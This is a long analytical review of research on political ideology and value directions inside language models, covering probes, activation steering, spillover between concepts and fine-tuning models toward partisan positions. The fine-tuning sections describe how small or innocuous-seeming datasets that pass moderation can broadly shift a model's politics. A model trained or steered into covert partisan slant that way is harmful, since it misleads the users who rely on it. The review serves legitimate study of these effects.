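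Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, asked models to reverse the letters of a lawmaker's name, a task unrelated to politics. The best heads still predicted DW-NOMINATE scores with correlations of 0.68 to 0.77 across three models, compared with 0.83 to 0.88 for the political prompt. Much of the signal therefore comes from recognising the politician, whether or not the model is about to write from that person's point of view. For members of the European Parliament, who probably appear less often in English training text, the correlations were only 0.42 to 0.67.

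Steering is a better test of whether the direction has to do with opinions. Kim and colleagues added each head's probe weights to its activations, scaled by the activations' standard deviation, while the models wrote 1,134 short essays on nine issues. GPT-4o then rated how liberal or conservative each essay was. The correlation between steering strength and rated slant was 0.61 in Llama 2 and just under 0.40 in the other two models. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion and less well on free speech and trust in science. When steering was stronger than the maximum used in the main experiment, fewer than 40% of the essays were coherent.

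The effect of a push depends heavily on the layer, and a direction that predicts ideology can be useless for controlling it. In Llama 2, many heads in layers 22 to 32 also predict ideology, but pushing them had practically no effect on the essays (a correlation of -0.02, compared with 0.54 for layers 1 to 21).

### Does the direction carry over to other tasks?

If a model had one general political direction, steering the model along it should affect any political task. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) found the direction the same way Kim and colleagues did and tried it on three tasks.

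In the first task, the model judged whether 240 policy statements leaned liberal or conservative. Llama 2 called most of them conservative when Zhang pushed it to the left and most of them liberal when Zhang pushed it to the right, as if its own position had become the centre. Qwen 2.5 mostly did the same. Llama 3.1 usually did the opposite, labelling more statements "liberal" when pushed to the left, perhaps simply because the push makes that word more likely. The sign of the correlation between the push and the labels could also depend on how many heads Zhang steered. In Llama 3.1, the correlation was -0.55 with 32 heads and 0.94 with 64.

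In the second task, Zhang had Llama 2 rewrite the statements neutrally. Steering the model left introduced phrases such as "systemic oppression", while steering it right made the rewrites more conservative and sometimes incoherent.

The models' voting choices were much harder to change. Zhang told each model to answer as a liberal or as a conservative, and asked whether that person would vote for Joe Biden or Donald Trump. The liberal persona chose Biden almost regardless of the steering. In Llama 2, steering the conservative persona further right made a vote for Biden more likely.

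Zhang concludes that models hold political ideology in several partly separate structures, and that the structure behind political language differs slightly from the one behind votes. The liberal voter is weak evidence for this, because the word "liberal" in the prompt nearly determines the answer. Zhang's master's thesis, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), which extends the paper, similarly suggests that the prompt may fix the model's state so firmly that steering can change little. Llama 2's conservative voter is harder to dismiss. Zhang suggests that training the model to be agreeable may have given it a default preference for Biden, but the experiments don't test this.

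### Four directions instead of one

Hu and colleagues think a single left-right axis is the wrong thing to look for. They point to France's National Front, which people commonly call far right although it supports left-leaning economic policies. A probe trained on "left" and "right" text may mix such positions. They therefore split politics into four dimensions: equality against markets, internationalism against nationalism, liberty against authority, and progress against tradition. They extracted a separate direction for each dimension in eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

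The researchers compared the difference of means and the probe with a third method, which takes the differences between paired left and right statements and finds the direction along which these vary most. The probes classified 92 to 96% of new statements correctly, depending on the model. The third method did little better than chance in several models, but the researchers still used it to steer Mistral-7B. Apparently, a direction can be useful for steering even when it classifies statements poorly, which is the reverse of what was found for the late heads in Llama 2.

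Hu and colleagues say their four dimensions remove the confounds of a single axis. Part of their evidence is that in Llama 3 8B, the directions for economic equality and civil authority are similar at layer 8 but slightly opposed at layer 28. But they used the same four dimensions at both layers, so using four dimensions can't alone explain why the two directions separated. The similarity at layer 8 may also come partly from vocabulary, since early layers tend to reflect the words themselves more than their meaning. The researchers described each position to GPT-4o with a list of keywords, and "regulation" is on the lists for both equality and authority.

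They also found that their probes lost less accuracy on statements from new sources than a probe trained on a single left-right axis. This is a fairer comparison, although the sources weren't entirely new. The test statements came from the online quiz 8values and the media-rating site AllSides, which had also supplied the keywords and headlines for the training data. The result supports using four directions rather than one, but it doesn't show that these four are the model's own divisions, because the researchers chose them in advance, along with which end of each to call left.

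### What a successful intervention proves

If pushing the model's activations along a direction changes the output in the expected way, and a push of the same size in a random direction doesn't, then the direction can influence the output. This does not show that the model normally uses the direction when it forms an answer.

In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) steered 256 attention heads of Llama 3.1 8B with vectors computed as differences between mean activations on English texts. The vectors also shifted answers to a political questionnaire in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French, which suggests that the model shares some political structure across languages. But each push moved a head by 25 times the standard deviation of its activations along the steering direction. Ordinary text would practically never move a head that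 far, so the result is weak evidence of how the model behaves without the push. In Turkish, one of the two pushes also raised the number of unusable answers on a 62-item test from about 1 to 33.

Later layers can also undo a change made by steering. When Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B to the right and asked about taxing the rich, the middle layers favoured the word "negative", but the last two layers replaced it with the beginning of "subjective". Steering had changed the model's internal state but had not produced the matching opinion.

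Ablation is closer to a test of normal use, because it removes something the model produced itself. If political answers became neutral when researchers removed the direction, and partisan again when they restored it, they would have good reason to think the model relies on it. Zou and colleagues asked for both tests in 2023. Tam tested removal, with mixed results, but none of these studies tested restoration.

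Successful steering also doesn't show that the direction is the only one. Researchers have changed the political output of Llama 3.1 8B with a probe trained on tweets at layer 18, with probes trained on lawmakers' names in up to 96 attention heads, and with differences of means in 256 heads. These are different vectors in different parts of the model, and they may have different side effects. If steering with one of them also changes the model's answers on another topic, that effect may be specific to the vector rather than a general feature of the model's politics. Researchers would have to repeat the test with the other vectors to find out.

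## Do the angles between directions predict what moves together?

If steering works like vector arithmetic, pushing a model along one direction also moves it along another, in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them. The best evidence for this comes from directions for everyday adjectives, where researchers can also check the angles against human ratings.

### Spillover between adjectives

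Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard, ugly–beautiful and weak–strong. The ratings are strongly correlated. For example, people tend to call the same things soft and kind. Three underlying dimensions capture most of the differences in how people rate words: evaluation (good or bad), potency (strong or weak) and activity (active or passive). Kozlowski and Boutyline asked whether a language model's activations have the same structure, and whether that structure governs spillover.

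Their human data came from an online survey of 1,750 people, roughly representative of the US population, who rated 360 words on 32 scales. Each person rated only some of the combinations, so about 24 people rated each word on each scale. For the models, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers averaged the activations from four short prompts about each word to get one point per word. They then measured how far each point lay along each of the 32 axes they had computed from antonyms. These positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with correlations ranging from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

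The angles between the axes also matched the survey, in that when people's ratings on two scales rose and fell together across the words, the model's axes for those scales tended to have a high cosine. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, had already made this comparison with embeddings, the fixed vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. In Gemma 3 12B, they found a correlation of 0.76 between the cosines and the survey.

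To measure spillover, Kozlowski and Boutyline asked the model whether it associated a word, say "piano", more with "soft" or with "hard", and recorded the probability of each answer. Then they pushed the activation of "piano" towards "beautiful", by a third of the activation's length, and asked again. They applied the push only where the word "piano" stood in the prompt, so it could affect the answer only by changing how the model represented the piano. Over all 360 words and nearly 1,000 ordered pairs of axes, the cosine between two axes strongly predicted the direction and size of the spillover.

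The axes also overlap a lot. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. If the 32 axes were perpendicular, each component would account for 1/32 of the variance, so the top three would account for about 9%. They actually accounted for more than 45% in the small model and more than 33% in the large one. These three components span nearly the same space as the three from the survey, and the first is recognisably good–bad in both.

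So a push towards "beautiful" or "kind" is also a considerable push towards "good", and much of the spillover may come from this shared component. Something similar could happen in political steering. If a direction for conservatism had a component along good–bad, a push along the conservatism direction would change how the model evaluates many things with no particular connection to conservatism.

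None of this involves political opinions, though. The survey had scales such as free–unfree and equal–unequal, but people used them to rate words like "army" and "city", not policies. The embedding study left out a liberal–conservative scale because ratings on it varied too much for a reliable average. This is a limitation because people disagree about whether "liberal" goes with "good", and Kozlowski and colleagues found that a model's angle between the two depends on its political persona.

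### Why the larger model moved less

Spillover was much smaller in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the effect on the target axis was also roughly ten times smaller. They think the large model is more resistant to steering, rather than better at keeping its concepts separate.

A neighbouring attribute's movement needs to be measured relative to the target's. Suppose a push moves the target by 20 points and the neighbour by 5 in the small model, and by 2 and 0.5 in the large one. The neighbour moves a quarter as far as the target in both models, so the two attributes are equally entangled in both. The researchers' explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, because the large model's axes also share less variance (33%, compared with 45% in the small model).

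A small spillover can also be an artefact of measuring in probabilities. In Qwen3 1.7B, many pairs of axes seemed to have no effect on each other because the model was already nearly certain of its answers. Moving an answer from 1% to 2% looks negligible, but the same change in log-odds would move an answer from 50% to 67%. Measuring the effects in logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities, made the cluster of zeros disappear. The same problem can arise with political questionnaires, where a model may give the same answer nearly every time before and after steering.

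### Schwartz's circle as a test of value vectors

Testing the geometry of values requires a prediction of what the angles should be, and Schwartz's circle of values supplies one. The circle runs from self-direction, stimulation and hedonism to achievement and power, then to security, tradition and conformity, then to benevolence and universalism, and back to self-direction. People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours too, and less about the values opposite. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) stresses that the negative correlations between opposing values are essential to the theory. It also notes that four broad segments of the circle emerge very regularly in human data: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence.

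For the 20 values that Abootorabi and colleagues used, the predicted similarity of two values $k$ steps apart is

$$T = \cos(18^\circ \times k)$$

Stimulation and hedonism are neighbours on the circle, so their predicted similarity is 0.95. Values a quarter of the circle apart have a predicted similarity of 0. Achievement and being a dependable member of one's group are ten steps apart, on opposite sides of the circle, so their predicted similarity is -1.

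The researchers assembled about 26,000 questions, each with an answer that expresses a certain value and an answer that is neutral about it, and used 200 per value. They compared seven steering methods. Some of these rotate the activation or move it along a curve instead of adding a vector, so the researchers defined each method's direction as the average shift it causes:

$$v_b = \text{average of } (a^{\text{steered}} - a^{\text{original}})$$

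They subtracted the mean of the 20 vectors from each one, which removes what the values have in common, and then computed the cosine for each of the 190 pairs. The match with the circle is the rank correlation between these cosines and the predicted ones. The gain on the target is the increase, in percentage points, in how often the model picks the answer that expresses the value.

| Method | Source of the direction | Match with circle (Qwen3.5 9B / Llama 3.1 8B) | Gain on target (Qwen / Llama) |
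|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | differences between activations | 0.51 / 0.42 | 10.0 / 19.9 |
| CAA | differences between activations | 0.46 / 0.50 | 11.7 / 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | differences between activations | 0.40 / 0.49 | 9.4 / 17.6 |
| ODESteer | differences between activations | 0.27 / 0.31 | 9.7 / 6.6 |
| BiPO | optimised on behaviour | 0.12 / 0.11 | 8.9 / 6.3 |
| OPT | optimised on behaviour | 0.11 / -0.05 | 9.6 / 6.0 |
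| COLD-Steer | optimised on behaviour | 0.03 / -0.04 | 5.5 / 7.5 |
| No steering | raw activations | 0.22 / 0.24 | – |

The difference-based vectors match the circle better than the model's raw activations do, and the optimised vectors match it worse. This is probably because a difference between activations depends on where the model places the two sorts of answer, while optimisation can produce any vector that makes the desired answer more likely, whether or not the model normally represents the value that way.

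On Qwen, the methods OPT and SphericalSteer gained almost the same amount on the target (9.6 and 9.4 points), but their matches with the circle were 0.11 and 0.40. The claim that both types steer about equally well does not hold on Llama, where three of the difference-based methods gained 18 to 20 points and the optimised ones only 6 to 7.5. But ODESteer gained 6.6 points there, about as much as the optimised methods, and still matched the circle at 0.31.

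Success on the target is therefore weak evidence that a vector fits the value structure. Within each model, the methods with larger gains tended to match the circle better (a rank correlation of 0.79 across the seven methods in the table), but that is a small sample, and the exceptions are large. Optimised vectors carry a particular risk of side effects that come from the vector itself rather than from the model's politics.

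### How much a correlation of 0.5 explains

Even the best match, SAS on Qwen, leaves most of the variation unexplained. Its linear correlation is also 0.51, so the circle accounts for about a quarter of the variance in the cosines (0.51² = 0.26). Knowing two values' positions on the circle reduces the typical error in guessing their cosine by only 14%. Human questionnaire data also fit the circle only approximately, so a perfect match shouldn't be expected. Still, a researcher who assumed that a model's values follow Schwartz's arrangement would be badly wrong about many pairs.

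Some of the match may also come from the data. Many arguments in the dataset have several value labels, and an argument labelled with both benevolence and universalism serves as an example for both vectors, which makes them more alike. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this by choosing arguments with a single label wherever they could, which was about half the time. On Qwen, the match fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. The match for raw activations also fell, from 0.22 to 0.12, so part of the drop probably comes from the change of sample. Shared labels can't fully explain the match, because the optimised vectors came from the same arguments and hardly matched the circle. The results also held with a fresh sample and with a full paraphrase of the questions and answers.

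*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found the same kind of problem in a speech model. About a third of the apparent similarity between emotion directions came from the voices of the speakers they shared. The paper corrected for this by computing each direction twice, from separate groups of speakers, and comparing the two versions. The anger direction from one group had a cosine of 0.65 with the anger direction from the other and 0.60 with surprise, so a cosine of 0.60 in this model means practically the same emotion. The two sadness directions were much closer to each other than to any other emotion. The gap between an emotion's similarity to itself and to its nearest neighbor separated the emotions that steering could produce from those it couldn't, which supports the idea that angles matter. Few studies of political directions report a baseline like this for their cosines.

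### Steering one value and measuring the other nineteen

Abootorabi and colleagues also measured the spillover. They steered the model towards each value in turn, tested it on the questions for every other value, and recorded the changes in a 20-by-20 table. The table has 380 effects off the diagonal.

The raw numbers mix several things. Some vectors push hard and improve the answers on nearly everything, which raises a whole row. Questions about some values are easy to improve, which raises a whole column. The researchers therefore removed the row and column averages, so that what remains is specific to the pair. They then multiplied each remaining effect by the similarity that the circle predicts and averaged the results:

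$$\frac{1}{380}\sum_{A \neq B} T_{\text{res}}[A,B]\,\cos(18^\circ \times k_{AB})$$

Here $T_{\text{res}}[A,B]$ is the effect of steering towards A on value B, after this correction. A method scores high if steering towards a value raises neighbouring values and lowers opposite ones. Difference-based methods generally scored well, while optimised methods scored near zero.

Another test measured how steadily the effects declined with distance round the circle, regardless of their size. A score of 1 meant a perfect decline. Difference-based methods scored from 0.33 to 0.83 on Qwen and from 0.43 to 0.99 on Llama. Optimised methods scored between 0.08 and 0.20 on Qwen and below zero on Llama, where they tended to help opposing values more than neighbouring ones.

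Spillover was more predictable when the directions matched the circle more closely. Across the 14 combinations of method and model, this match had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the spillover score. The correlation for the gain on the target was 0.78, and with 14 data points that difference means little. The spillover score also grows with the strength of the steering, which may be why the gain predicts it so well. On a measure that uses only the order of the effects, geometry had a larger advantage over the gain (0.18).

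The researchers compared both the angles and the spillover with the theory, and found that methods whose angles match it well also produce spillover that matches it well. This comparison of methods doesn't establish that the cosine between two values' vectors predicts how much one value will move when someone steers the other. The adjective experiment is better evidence on that question.

### Larger models and instruction tuning

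The value geometry is generally clearer in larger models. With CAA, the match rose from 0.25 in the 0.8B version of Qwen3.5 to 0.34, 0.41 and 0.46 in the 2B, 4B and 9B versions, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the 1B and 12B versions of Gemma 3. But the 31B version of Gemma 4 reached only 0.38, less than the smaller Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Small differences between models should be treated with caution, because the paper reports two figures for CAA on Llama 3.1 8B, 0.50 in its comparison of methods and 0.37 in its comparison of model families.

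Instruction tuning had the opposite effect, lowering the match in Qwen3.5 9B from 0.51 to 0.33 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.24 for CAA. The best results therefore come from base models, which few people use as chatbots.

The broad layout seems to survive, however. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) studied the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B. For each of ten Schwartz values, the study computed one vector from answers that expressed the value unprompted and another from answers given under an instruction to prioritise it, then extracted the direction the two share. Two principal components captured 72.5% of the variance among these ten directions. After the model's map was rotated and scaled to fit the theory's, the four broad segments matched well (an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7). The fitting step and the coarser groups make this an easier test than ranking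 190 separate pairs, so the figures aren't comparable. Instruction tuning may blur the fine order of the values more than their main groups.

### A value graph that contradicts the theory

Kang and colleagues reached a less encouraging conclusion about how human-like these structures are. They built a graph of 17 values using a standard causal discovery method, which links two values only if they remain related when other values are held fixed, and then tries to give each link a direction. They tested whether this graph or a reference graph meant to represent the human structure better predicted the side effects of steering on new roles and questions.

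When a role prompt changed a value in Gemma-2B-IT, the values downstream of it in the model's own graph changed 69% of the time and the other values 56% of the time. The model's own graph predicted changes best in Llama 3 8B steered through its internal features, where the rates were 74% and 46%. In all four combinations of model and steering method, values marked as downstream in the reference graph changed less often than those marked as unaffected. In Gemma with role prompts, for example, the rates were 51% and 60%.

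Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structures differ significantly from those of humans. But GPT-4o, not people, drew the reference graph, using Schwartz's theory as a guide, and the 17 items include some that aren't on Schwartz's circle, such as anxiety disorder and breadth of interest. This graph's failure is therefore weak evidence about people. The scoring also counted only whether a value changed, not in which direction. The arrows in the models' own graphs are doubtful too, because a role can change two values at once without either influencing the other.

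So the contrast with Steering Geometry is smaller than it looks, since both studies found regularities in what moves together that human theory describes imperfectly. Kang and colleagues used two fairly small instruction-tuned models, where a weak match is to be expected. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) got a much closer match. It prompted models with particular values to simulate whole populations, gave them a standard values questionnaire, and found high correlations with the human pattern in every model. But a prompt that names a value may lead the model to fill in the values that usually accompany it, which a role such as "energy manager" does less.

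### Where the cosine gets the sign wrong

*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against relying on angles. The team steered three models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, along directions for behaviours such as thoroughness, conciseness and refusal. A separate model scored the answers on all 67 behaviours in the study. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours showed a significant side effect, while random directions had almost none, so the side effects were real. But the cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refined versions of the cosine explained 23%.

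Part of the problem is that the cosine between A and B is the same as the cosine between B and A, so it predicts the same spillover both ways. But among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

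This can happen because the vector that produces a behaviour needn't be the vector that best detects it. Take two steering directions in a plane, $v_A = (1, 0)$ and $v_B = (0.5, 0.87)$, which have a cosine of 0.5. Suppose that the model's display of behaviour A depends on the activation's position along $r_A = (1, -1)$, and behaviour B on its position along $r_B = (0.5, 0.87)$. Then

$$v_A \cdot r_B = 0.5 \qquad v_B \cdot r_A = 0.5 - 0.87 = -0.37$$

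Steering towards A increases B, but steering towards B reduces A. Each vector still increases its own target, since $v_A \cdot r_A$ and $v_B \cdot r_B$ are both about 1.

Ong and colleagues built their forecast on this distinction. They trained a probe for each behaviour on ordinary text, and estimated a matrix $W$ that describes how a change at the steered layer carries through to a later one. The predicted effect of steering A on B is then $(W v_A) \cdot r_B$. For the effects predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Because the forecast uses only the model's internals and no steering, this shows that side effects do follow from how the model represents things, although the angle between two steering vectors summarises that poorly.

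They also found that a single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the side effects. It runs from long, explanatory answers to terse ones. As with good–bad in the adjective experiment, many apparent links between pairs of behaviours may come from one broad factor that nobody meant to change.

A more direct test of the role of angles is to make the directions perpendicular and see whether the spillover stops. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim) ran this test on the directions for the Big Five personality traits, which overlap substantially in Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model. According to Ong and colleagues, removing the overlap did not eliminate the interference between traits.

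The adjective experiment probably worked so well because it measured each attribute with the same sort of words that defined its axis. The soft–hard axis came from antonyms like "soft" and "hard", and the model had to choose between two such words. Ong and colleagues scored free text, where many other things affect whether an answer seems thorough. Political steering is closer to Ong and colleagues' setup, because a direction computed from tweets or lawmakers' names has to change answers about prisons or taxes. So the cosine between two political directions is likely to predict spillover less well than it does for adjectives.

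## Where do models end up after training on political material?

Fine-tuning a model on a single topic can measure spillover without predicting it from angles, because any change on other topics is spillover. If the training data cover all of politics, where the model ends up mostly shows that the training worked.

### The first left, right and centrist models

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into three political models. Rozado trained LeftWingGPT on about 34,000 snippets from magazines such as The Atlantic, books by writers such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz, and left-leaning answers generated by GPT-3.5. RightWingGPT's data came from National Review, the economist Thomas Sowell and similar sources. DepolarizingGPT, which was meant to integrate both perspectives, was trained on material from the Institute for Cultural Evolution, a think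 tank.

Rozado gave the models 11 political tests, including the Political Compass, an online questionnaire that places people on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). LeftWingGPT and RightWingGPT scored on their intended sides, and DepolarizingGPT scored near the centre. Rozado later compared text from the two partisan models with remarks by members of Congress, and LeftWingGPT's language strongly resembled that of Democrats.

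Rozado points out that a score near the centre is ambiguous. A model whose answers support nationalising the banks and banning abortion can get the same total as one whose answers are mild on both. DepolarizingGPT seemed consistently moderate. The base models that Rozado tested also scored near the centre, but only because their often incoherent answers cancelled out.

We can learn little from these models about how values are connected, because their training data already covered many political topics. The same is true of the models in Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024), which were trained on posts from Truth Social, a platform popular with conservatives, and from political forums on Reddit.

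To measure spillover, Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on one topic at a time. They had GPT-4 write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to about 1,000 questions on each of six topics, including immigration, race and science. They removed questions that overlapped with another topic from the training data. GPT-4 then labelled the trained models' answers as left, neutral or right, which gives a score from -1 to 1 on each topic:

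$$S = \text{share of right answers} - \text{share of left answers}$$

Training on one topic usually moved a model's answers on other topics in the same direction. For example, GPT-3.5 gave strongly right-leaning answers about science after training on right-leaning answers about race. A hundred examples were enough for a robust shift, and the effect persisted when political examples made up only 2% of the training data.

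The largest shifts were to the right, but both models started on the left on most topics and so had more room to move right. On a scale from -1 to 1, a model that starts at -0.8 can move 1.8 to the right and only 0.2 to the left. The larger shifts therefore don't mean that right-wing views spread more easily.

Chen and colleagues also caution that their measurements might reflect partisan phrases the model has picked up, which GPT-4 recognises on any topic, rather than partisan positions. Human annotators and two other language models largely agreed with GPT-4's labels, but they could have been responding to the same phrases.

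### Five positions instead of two

Training can also aim at more specific positions. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three small models towards five positions in American politics: progressive left, mainstream left, centre, mainstream right and conservative right. Much of their data came from statements by 447 politicians, whom they sorted into the five groups by the bills they had co-sponsored.

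The extremes were well separated, but neighbouring positions often weren't. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, which runs from -10 to 10, the progressive models averaged 7.4 points to the left of the centrist ones. The two left positions were 1.0 point apart and the two right positions were 1.9 points apart, and neither difference was statistically significant.

Paschalides and colleagues also asked the models whether they would co-sponsor 1,000 real bills, and scored the choices from 0 (most progressive) to 1 (most conservative). Mistral, trained towards the mainstream right, scored 0.72, within one standard deviation of the average for real members of Congress in that group. When the researchers only prompted the original Mistral to take the same position, it scored 0.75, which is 1.7 standard deviations above the average. After training, Llama 3 scored slightly less conservative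 than its human counterparts.

Training a model to the right can make it behave much like an ordinary conservative legislator, at least on this test. The evidence is limited because the prompt gave the party of each bill's sponsor, so a model could score well just by siding with its party. The test also wouldn't show whether the model had started to praise dictators.

### Broad shifts from narrow data

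Graham and colleagues used data that a company might train on without expecting any political effect. Their main datasets had 50 to 200 questions on economics, music or workplace policy. Anthropic's Claude models wrote the answers. For the economics sets, the researchers told Claude to write dry academic prose and not to mention parties, politicians or culture-war topics. Every dataset passed OpenAI's moderation check.

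Econ-Right, Econ-Left and Econ-Balanced are versions of GPT-4.1 trained on right-leaning, left-leaning and balanced answers to the 200 economics questions. Their "Assistant" versions were trained on the same answers rewritten in a chatbot's friendly tone. Music-Right and Music-Left were trained on 100 short answers about musical taste, which favour country music for Music-Right and pop, indie and hip-hop for Music-Left. HR-DEI-Focus was trained on about 50 answers by an imaginary workplace consultant who emphasises diversity and inclusion.

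A judge, also GPT-4.1, scored the political lean of each model's open-ended answers from 0 (right) to 1 (left). The researchers asked each question several times, and the shift is the average score after fine-tuning minus the average before it:

$$\text{shift} = \bar{s}_{\text{after}} - \bar{s}_{\text{before}}$$

Negative numbers are shifts to the right. Graham and colleagues call the range of topics with a significant average shift the breadth of generalisation.

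The mean shift on topics outside the training data was -0.186 for Econ-Right and +0.168 for Econ-Left. A second tabulation, over ten ideological categories, gives -0.20 and +0.20. Both models shifted significantly in all ten categories. Econ-Right shifted most on criminal justice (-0.32) and the environment (-0.25), and least on cultural taste (-0.13). It also shifted on everyday matters such as consumer preferences (-0.18), but barely changed on the control questions about hobbies and games (-0.02).

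HR-DEI-Focus shifted by +0.152, or 90% of Econ-Left's shift, after training on a quarter as many examples. The scoring may have contributed to this, because the judge is instructed to count an emphasis on systemic explanations as left-leaning, and the HR answers routinely present individual complaints as systemic problems. A model that learned only this habit would score as more left-wing on almost any topic.

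The researchers took several steps to rule out the possibility that the shifts came from the judge, including having three other models rescore the answers. The scores almost always agreed on the direction of the shifts, but not on their size. GPT-4o's scores gave shifts of -0.14 and +0.24, while Claude Sonnet 5's gave -0.21 and +0.15. These experiments therefore can't show whether models move more easily to the left or to the right.

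The researchers also replaced the judge with 159 forced choices between a left-coded and a right-coded answer. GPT-4.1 picked the left-coded answer 70% of the time before training, compared with 42% for Econ-Right and 86% for Econ-Left. Reversing the order of the options changed Econ-Right's majority choice on 40% of the questions, so they averaged over both orders. If the right-coded option had always come first, the shift would have looked about 40% larger.

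One result suggests that some of the spillover comes from words rather than values. The right-trained models chose "right" slightly more often than before when asked questions such as which way to turn at a fork in the road (49% instead of 45% for Econ-Right), and the left-trained models chose it less often (36% for Econ-Left). The same happened with port and starboard but not with east and west. The researchers think the cause may be a shallow association between words.

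### Prompting with the same examples

The training may only bring out associations that GPT-4.1 already had. To test this with few-shot prompting, Graham and colleagues put five randomly chosen training examples into the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They define amplification as the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from the prompt.

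On new economics questions, prompting produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. The right-leaning prompt shifted the model by -0.21, compared with -0.26 for Econ-Right, and the left-leaning prompt shifted it by +0.17, compared with +0.24 for Econ-Left. On other topics, averaged over the ten categories, the left-leaning prompt shifted the model by +0.15, about three quarters of the shift from fine-tuning, but the right-leaning prompt shifted it by only -0.01, compared with about -0.2 from fine-tuning.

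The researchers conclude that few-shot prompting takes little compute and can predict the direction of fine-tuning's effect, though not its full size. This works well for Econ-Left. For Econ-Right, the prediction would have been wrong on criminal justice, where the prompt moved the answers 0.11 to the left and fine-tuning moved them 0.31 to the right.

Amplification also doesn't isolate the effect of changing the weights, because the prompted model was given five examples while the fine-tuned model was trained on 200 examples for four epochs. A prompt with all 200 would be a fairer comparison. Five right-leaning answers about taxes may be too few to override GPT-4.1's usual left lean on other topics, whereas five left-leaning answers match it.

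### "Right" training that ends in different quadrants

The Political Compass has an economic axis and a social axis, so it can show whether two right-trained models have moved to the same place, which the single left-right score used so far can't. Graham and colleagues gave the models its 62 propositions, with the four possible answers listed in both orders, and took the answer with the highest average probability. Negative scores mean left on the economic axis and libertarian on the social axis.

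| Model | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Music-Right | +3.38 | +6.10 |
| Econ-Right-Assistant | +1.38 | -5.95 |
| Econ-Balanced | -3.50 | -5.74 |
| Econ-Right | -4.00 | -6.62 |
| GPT-4.1 before training | -8.38 | -8.10 |
| Econ-Left-Assistant | -8.75 | -8.15 |
| Music-Left | -9.63 | -8.82 |
| Econ-Left | -10.00 | -9.49 |

Three models whose training was labeled "right" ended up in three different quadrants. Econ-Right-Assistant ended up economically right and socially libertarian, Music-Right ended up economically right and authoritarian, and Econ-Right remained on the libertarian left.

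Subtracting the starting point gives the path of each model:

$$\text{Econ-Right-Assistant: } (1.38, -5.95) - (-8.38, -8.10) = (9.76, 2.15)$$

$$\text{Music-Right: } (3.38, 6.10) - (-8.38, -8.10) = (11.76, 14.20)$$

For each point they moved to the economic right, Econ-Right-Assistant moved 0.22 points towards authority and Music-Right moved 1.21. If both trainings had pushed GPT-4.1 along a single left-right direction, and the test responded proportionally, the two ratios would be the same. The test isn't quite proportional, since an answer counts as changed only when a different option becomes the most likely, but this effect would have to be very strong to explain a more than fivefold difference.

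The Wahl-O-Mat, a voting-advice tool from a German government agency, gave similar results. It compares a user's answers to 38 policy statements with the parties' positions. Econ-Right-Assistant's answers best matched the positions of the pro-market Free Democrats (77%), and only 50% matched those of the AfD, the party furthest to the right in the Bundestag. Music-Right's answers were closest to the AfD (89%). Econ-Right's were still closest to the Greens, as GPT-4.1's had been before training.

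Surprisingly, answers about music moved GPT-4.1 further on economics than answers about economics did. Graham and colleagues suspect that the model infers an identity from the data and applies it to other topics, though they didn't test this. The music answers also express some values. One recommends country classics for children because they have "lyrics that aren't filthy", a hint of social conservatism that the economics answers lack.

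The spillover was also uneven. Training on right-leaning economics moved the social score by at most about 2 points, while training on right-coded music moved the economic score by nearly 12. As in Ong and colleagues' experiment, a single cosine can't explain both numbers. But the datasets differ in length, tone and content, so this is not a clean test of the geometry.

Econ-Right and Econ-Right-Assistant are easier to compare, because the rewriting was supposed to change only the tone of each answer and keep its arguments and lean. Yet the two models ended up 5.4 points apart on the economic axis. Econ-Right moved further right in open-ended answers (-0.20, compared with -0.13 for the Assistant version), but the Assistant version moved further right on the Compass, the Wahl-O-Mat and the forced choices. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of these differences may be due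 to chance.

Econ-Balanced ended up slightly to the right of Econ-Right on both axes of the Compass, although its training answers didn't take a side. GPT-4.1 starts so far left that learning to give balanced answers moves it to the right. Econ-Right's position on the Compass is therefore no evidence that it acquired a right-wing ideology. Its open-ended answers are better evidence, because training on the balanced data shifted answers of that kind by only -0.05. Even training on sports-team preferences changed a model's political answers in an experiment that Graham and colleagues cite.

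The left-trained models look much more alike, but they had little room to move. GPT-4.1 started 1.62 points from the left end of the economic axis, and Econ-Left reached it. We can't tell from this test whether different kinds of left-leaning training would also move models to different positions.

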